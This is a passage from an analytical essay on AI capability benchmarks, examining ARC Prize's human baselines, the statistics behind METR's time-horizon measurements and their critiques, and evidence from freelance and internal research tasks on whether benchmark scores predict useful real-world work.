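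Results on hidden games are better evidence. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system that runs an open model on a single graphics card without internet access. The system keeps confirmed and rejected rules in files. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, more than Astra scored with the standard harness. Written notes can evidently replace much of what the adapter does. But people designed this system for these games, so its score is weaker evidence of general ability than a score from a model nobody had prepared for them.

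### What a sound human baseline requires

A human baseline needs a description of who took the test. ARC Prize's participants varied in age, income and education, but all could come to a testing centre in San Francisco on a Monday, Wednesday or Friday. ARC Prize did not try to make its sample match any population, whereas Google DeepMind asks for a demographically representative sample in its framework. A convenience sample can show that untrained people can finish a game, but an average from it describes only people like those who took part.

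Pay and time limits affect how hard people try. ARC Prize paid participants $115 to $140 for the session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Staff prompted them to stop after 20 minutes on a game, and the limit was 30 minutes. Half of the failed attempts ended within six minutes, so many people gave up long before the limit. Moving on early may have earned them more. An average attempt lasted 8.9 minutes and, at a 42% success rate, earned about $2.10 in bonuses. A stuck player would therefore earn more by starting another game unless they had about an even chance of finishing within the next ten minutes. The human success rate might have been higher if people had played fewer games for larger bonuses.

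The success rate also depends on which results are excluded. ARC Prize left out sessions in which people rushed through games without much effort, and it did not count plays of 30 actions or fewer. Participants completed about nine games per session on average, which would make almost 4,400 plays for 486 people, but the paper reports 2,893 attempts. These exclusions may explain part of the difference. If most of the missing plays were failures, the success rate among all participants was lower than the published data suggest.

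The number of people per task should depend on the claim. Ten people may be enough to show that a game can be finished, but if five of them finish it, the true success rate could be anywhere from 24% to 76%. Averages over many games are much more precise. The hardest claim to support is that a model does better than a certain percentage of people, because that requires a total score for each person. Nobody in ARC Prize's study played all 135 games. With nine games each, a person's success rate has a margin of error of about ±32 percentage points, so differences between people would mostly reflect which games they happened to get. Item response theory could adjust for that, but it would be simpler to have some people take a much longer test.

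ARC Prize deserves credit for publishing every play of the public games, which lets outsiders find the 42% behind the "100%". For the private games, it could publish the number of plays and completions without revealing anything about how the games work. Readers could then compare people and models on the same games.

The people who select the tasks should also be different from those who supply the baseline. For example, GPQA Diamond includes only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly, so the human score would be 100% by ARC Prize's convention, and Gemini 3 Pro's 92.9% would be below it. The same model is 23 points ahead of the 69.7% that Inspect Evals lists for human experts.

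Paying a second group of players at ARC Prize's rates would cost roughly $9,000, half of what it cost to run GPT-6 Astra once with the adapter. This assumes that ten new people play each of the 55 semi-private games, for a total of 550 plays, which would take about 61 people playing nine games each.

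## Do results on a small set of tasks carry over to real work?

Most benchmark scores have no obvious connection to work. METR, a nonprofit research group, tries to provide one by measuring a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Many people read a five-hour horizon as a statement about jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people who share METR's chart for often implying that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

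Reanalyses support the long-run growth rate in METR's chart. The time horizon of any one recent model is much less certain, and evidence suggests that models do considerably worse on real work than on METR's tasks.

### From human times to a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. These professionals have, on average, about five years of relevant experience. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes. When METR has no reliable human time for a task, it mostly uses an expert's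 estimate.

METR then runs each model about six to eight times on every task, marks each run as a pass or a fail, and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the two-parameter formula from item response theory, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. The main change is that the difficulty comes from people's working times instead of the models' answers. In a simpler form, the odds of success are (h/t)^β.

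Suppose a model passes 8 of 10 tasks that take people 15 minutes and 2 of 10 tasks that take four hours. Its odds of passing are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The curve fits both results when h is 60 minutes and β is 1, since 60/15 = 4 and 60/240 = 1/4.

| Length of task | Chance of success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
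| 4 hours | 20% |
| 8 hours | 11% |

The model's 50% horizon is one hour, although it never tried a one-hour task. If it had passed one more of the four-hour tasks, its horizon would have been 84 minutes. With real data, the software finds the values of h and β that make all the results most likely. It also gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other, so a task from a family of 16 counts a quarter as much as a task unlike any other.

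At a model's 50% time horizon, success averages about half across tasks, but the model often passes or fails a particular task every time. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. It reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis of METR's data by the statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, finds the same pattern across models. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs all passed or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Running a model again on the same task therefore adds little information, and the precision of a time horizon depends mainly on the number of tasks.

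### Few long tasks, and fewer measured ones

The longest tasks matter most for the leading models, and METR has few of them. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31, one fewer than before the update, and had estimated the other 26.

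| Model | Tasks in the suite | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 170 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 228 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 228 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h |

The last row comes from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes that she doesn't take the figure of 12 hours literally. (The Opus 4.5 figures predate a correction in March 2026 that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.)

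No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit of 66 hours for Opus 4.6 depends on how the curve continues beyond the data. Extending the curve can lower a model's estimated horizon even when the model improves. Suppose a model passes 90% of 15-minute tasks and 70% of four-hour tasks. Extending the curve to a 50% pass rate gives a horizon of about 23 hours. If the model improves to 95% on the short tasks and stays at 70% on the long ones, the curve becomes steeper and the horizon falls to about 12 hours.

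METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the same effect in the real data. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

A handful of tasks can change a result even more. When METR left out the 34 tasks whose instructions or solutions are public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from five machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is good at this kind of problem in general, so METR attributes the drop to the small number of tasks.

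The lengths of the tasks are also uncertain. METR found that about 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. A task that an expert puts at 16 hours might therefore take anywhere from 4 to 64 hours. The longest listed times are likely to be overestimates, because a task is more likely to end up at the top of the list if its time is overestimated. METR tried to correct for this and estimates that the leading models' horizons should come down by about 30%, but it can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

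By early 2026 the suite had few tasks left that the best models failed. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged version as nearly saturated. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

### Why the growth rate is steadier than the horizons

If all of METR's human times were twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon would be twice as long too, but the time it takes for horizons to double would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical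 difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

An error that affects only the long tasks could still distort the growth rate. Suppose the best horizon rises from 30 minutes to eight hours in a year, which is four doublings, or one every three months. If the long tasks take people half as long as METR thinks, the horizon rose only to four hours, which is three doublings, or one every four months. METR has few measured times for long tasks, so it can't easily check for this. ErnestScribbler also worries that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, and asks METR for the data to test this.

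The choice of tasks also affects estimates of recent growth. For models released since 2023, METR estimated that time horizons doubled every 165 days with the old suite and every 131 days with the new one. At those rates, horizons would grow 4.6-fold and 6.9-fold in a year. Some of the difference may come from using fewer models in the second estimate, but METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Since 2019, the doubling time has been about seven months with either suite, although both calculations use the same old results for the earliest models.

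### Equal multiples of time are not equal gains

METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They let difficulty rise with the time a task takes people along a flexible curve, using the same curve for all the models. They found that the curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a task that takes people ten times as long is hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, METR's assumption is close to correct.

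A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 after a small improvement, while another tenfold rise, from 30 minutes to five hours, takes a much larger one. In an invented example, 3-minute tasks have a difficulty of 0, 30-minute tasks 0.3 and five-hour tasks 2.3, all with a discrimination of 1. If a model's horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30, its chance of completing a 30-minute task rises from 43% to 50%, and if its horizon then rises to five hours, its chance of completing a five-hour task rises from 12% to 50%. The two steps are the same size on METR's chart because it has a logarithmic scale.

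Nguyen and Fithian checked their statistical models by predicting results on groups of tasks they had left out of the fitting. Their predictions were better than METR's on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement was for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. The correction therefore matters more for the history of AI progress than for its current state, but Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve may also have flat or steep stretches for tasks longer than a day.

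They don't dispute the chart's most important feature, the exponential growth in measured horizons. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into hours, then rescaled the results to compare them with METR's horizons. The two sets of values were almost identical (R² = 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match). METR's chart may therefore show ability on these tasks well, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

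Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR's tasks represent real ones and that human time means the same thing across tasks. They say that many criticisms of time horizons concern these assumptions, which their analysis can't settle.

### The critics and METR's own warnings

*How to game the METR plot*, an essay from December 2025, raises one of the more serious objections. It points out that the old suite had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models at the time. Most were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning tasks, and OpenAI had said publicly that it was training its coding models in both. One or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon, as in the earlier example with ten four-hour tasks. The essay argues that the chart's trend is unlikely to hold for other work because the chart measures exactly what developers concentrate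 on, though it doesn't accuse them of training to improve their place on the chart.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* asks for tasks that take people between 16 hours and five days. It also criticizes METR for not testing models with Claude Code or Codex, the programs many engineers use to run them, even though much of the practical improvement in 2025 came from such software. METR now lists both among the harnesses it can choose for an evaluation, which addresses at least part of the criticism.

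METR accepts several of the critics' points. In a January 2026 note for METR on the original study's limitations, Thomas Kwa, a main author, writes that he doesn't know whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. METR mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do within a year or two, which could bias the choice of tasks. Developers can also train on any kind of task that software can grade, so a benchmark of such tasks will tend to overestimate performance on other work.

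Kwa also warns against applying a horizon from one field to another. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen. In some fields, the time a task takes a human hardly predicts whether a model will succeed, so a time horizon has little meaning there. OpenAI found no relation between the price of the freelance coding jobs in its SWE-Lancer benchmark and whether a model could do them, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why. Nguyen and Fithian cite Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found only a weak relation between human time and AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

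Even in software, people can't safely hand an AI every task shorter than its horizon. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. By METR's formula, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has a 98% horizon of 15 minutes if β is 1, but only about one minute if β is 0.6. METR's data can't establish which value of β is right at such high success rates. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths, with almost no errors in the tasks or their grading.

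He still stands by the long-run trend, in which the horizon doubles every six to seven months, and by the resulting forecast of a one-working-month (167-hour) horizon in 2030. The horizons METR measured range from seconds to hours, so a twofold error in any one of them has little effect on the trend.

### Tests of judgment

METR's later work looks more directly at the kinds of task its original suite left out. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and its full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original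 suite. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

Models do worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from clearly below it a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish, because people have to judge the results.

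Earlier in November, METR tried to measure the effect of AI on real research. According to Newsroom America, METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

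### Passing a test and doing useful work

Checking criterion validity requires measuring an outcome outside the test. For code, a natural outcome is whether a project's maintainers would accept a change. A change can pass every automatic test and still be hard to read, lack documentation or duplicate something the project already has.

METR's *June-August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes running an AI agent on a small set of real software tasks from a trial of how AI tools affect experienced developers' productivity. METR found that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the whole result than when software scores it. This is fairly direct evidence that passing a benchmark overstates how useful the code is, but it comes from few tasks and from agents that are now more than a year old.

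The gap could also change the ranking of models. Suppose model A passes the automatic tests on 60 of 100 tasks and maintainers accept 30 of its changes, while model B passes 55 and maintainers accept 40. A benchmark that uses only automatic tests would rank A first, although maintainers accept more of B's changes.

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis, worth $600 each on average. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and count a project as automated if the AI's version is at least as good. When the index came out, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent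 of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5's result as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.

These models were already far beyond the level at which older benchmarks saturate, so high scores on other benchmarks didn't mean that they could do most freelance work. But scores on the index are rising quickly, as they are on other benchmarks. Some of the rise may come from the software around the models, which the Center for AI Safety also improved. The index also has too few projects to separate models with similar results. Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 is about five projects, and even if Opus 4.8 succeeded on every project that GPT-5.5 did, the exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.0625.

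Epoch AI tried the newest models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the organisation's standard for employees. The index could still help people choose between models if it ranked the six in the same order as their performance on this work. Six is a very small sample for testing this, because the rank correlation would have to be at least 0.89 to be statistically significant, compared with 0.65 for ten models.

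OpenAI has published figures from a much larger amount of real work. In a November 2026 post on research acceleration, it estimated that its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks employees gave them without help, where the hours are how long a person would take. This was up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

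Since 46% is close to half, these agents had a time horizon of roughly two to three hours on this work. Opus 4.6, a model from February, had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, and OpenAI's agents in October were presumably more capable. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that time horizons are much shorter on this work than on METR's tasks.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons at 80% success and finds that extrapolations from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios probably exaggerate the problem with METR's measurements. METR hadn't measured these models, so the comparison uses other people's predictions from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 80% horizon is also especially sensitive to the shape of the curve. Finally, METR's human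 times come from people who are new to the task. An employee who knows the project may need much less time for the same work, which would make the internal horizon shorter even if the AI performed equally well.

Naam's point about growth is harder to answer. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. A constant gap would matter less, because if horizons on real work were always a thirtieth of METR's, they would still double at the same rate, and METR's trend would be a good guide to progress. Four months is a short period, and employees may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. But if the gap keeps growing, even the growth rate on METR's tasks won't carry over to real work.

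### Evidence that would connect a score to work

Suppose a software company wants to know whether time horizons predict which models would be useful to its engineers. It could draw a random sample of 200 tasks from those its engineers finished last year, so that the sample doesn't favour tasks that someone thought an AI could do. The margin of error for a model that succeeds on half of them would be about ±7 percentage points. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, but many of the company's tasks would depend on earlier conversations or on knowing the code. The company should keep those tasks in the sample, because they are part of the work it wants the models to help with.

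Reviewers would then decide which changes to accept without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. The human changes serve as a baseline, because reviewers reject some of those too. If they accept 45% of the model's changes and 75% of the engineers', the model's changes are 60% as likely to be accepted, which is a fairer description than a 55% failure rate.

The company also has to count the time its engineers spend instructing the AI and checking and repairing its work. Suppose a task takes an engineer four hours, while instructing an AI to do it and checking the result takes the engineer one hour. If the AI fails, the engineer does the whole task by hand.

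| AI's success rate | Time for instructions and checking | Average time per task | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | 3 hours | 25% |
| 80% | 1 hour | 1.8 hours | 55% |
| 50% | 2.5 hours | 4.5 hours | −12.5% |

A model with a four-hour time horizon could save time or waste it, depending on how hard its work is to check. Kwa similarly says that estimating a research speed-up from time horizons requires detailed records of how people spend their time with AI.

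Finally, the time horizon has to improve on predictions made from a model's release date alone. Across several years of models, almost any benchmark will correlate with usefulness, because both rise with release date. Suppose the company tests 20 models and finds correlations of 0.9 between horizon and accepted changes, between horizon and release date, and between release date and accepted changes. After adjusting for release date, the correlation between horizon and accepted changes falls to 0.47, with a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.76. The horizon probably adds some information, but 20 models aren't enough to tell how much.

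A more convincing test would be to predict results for models that don't exist yet. The company could fit the relationship on this year's models, predict how many changes its reviewers will accept from next year's, and compare the errors with those of a prediction based on release date alone. It would have to repeat the test from time to time, because the relationship could weaken as developers train their models on tasks like METR's.
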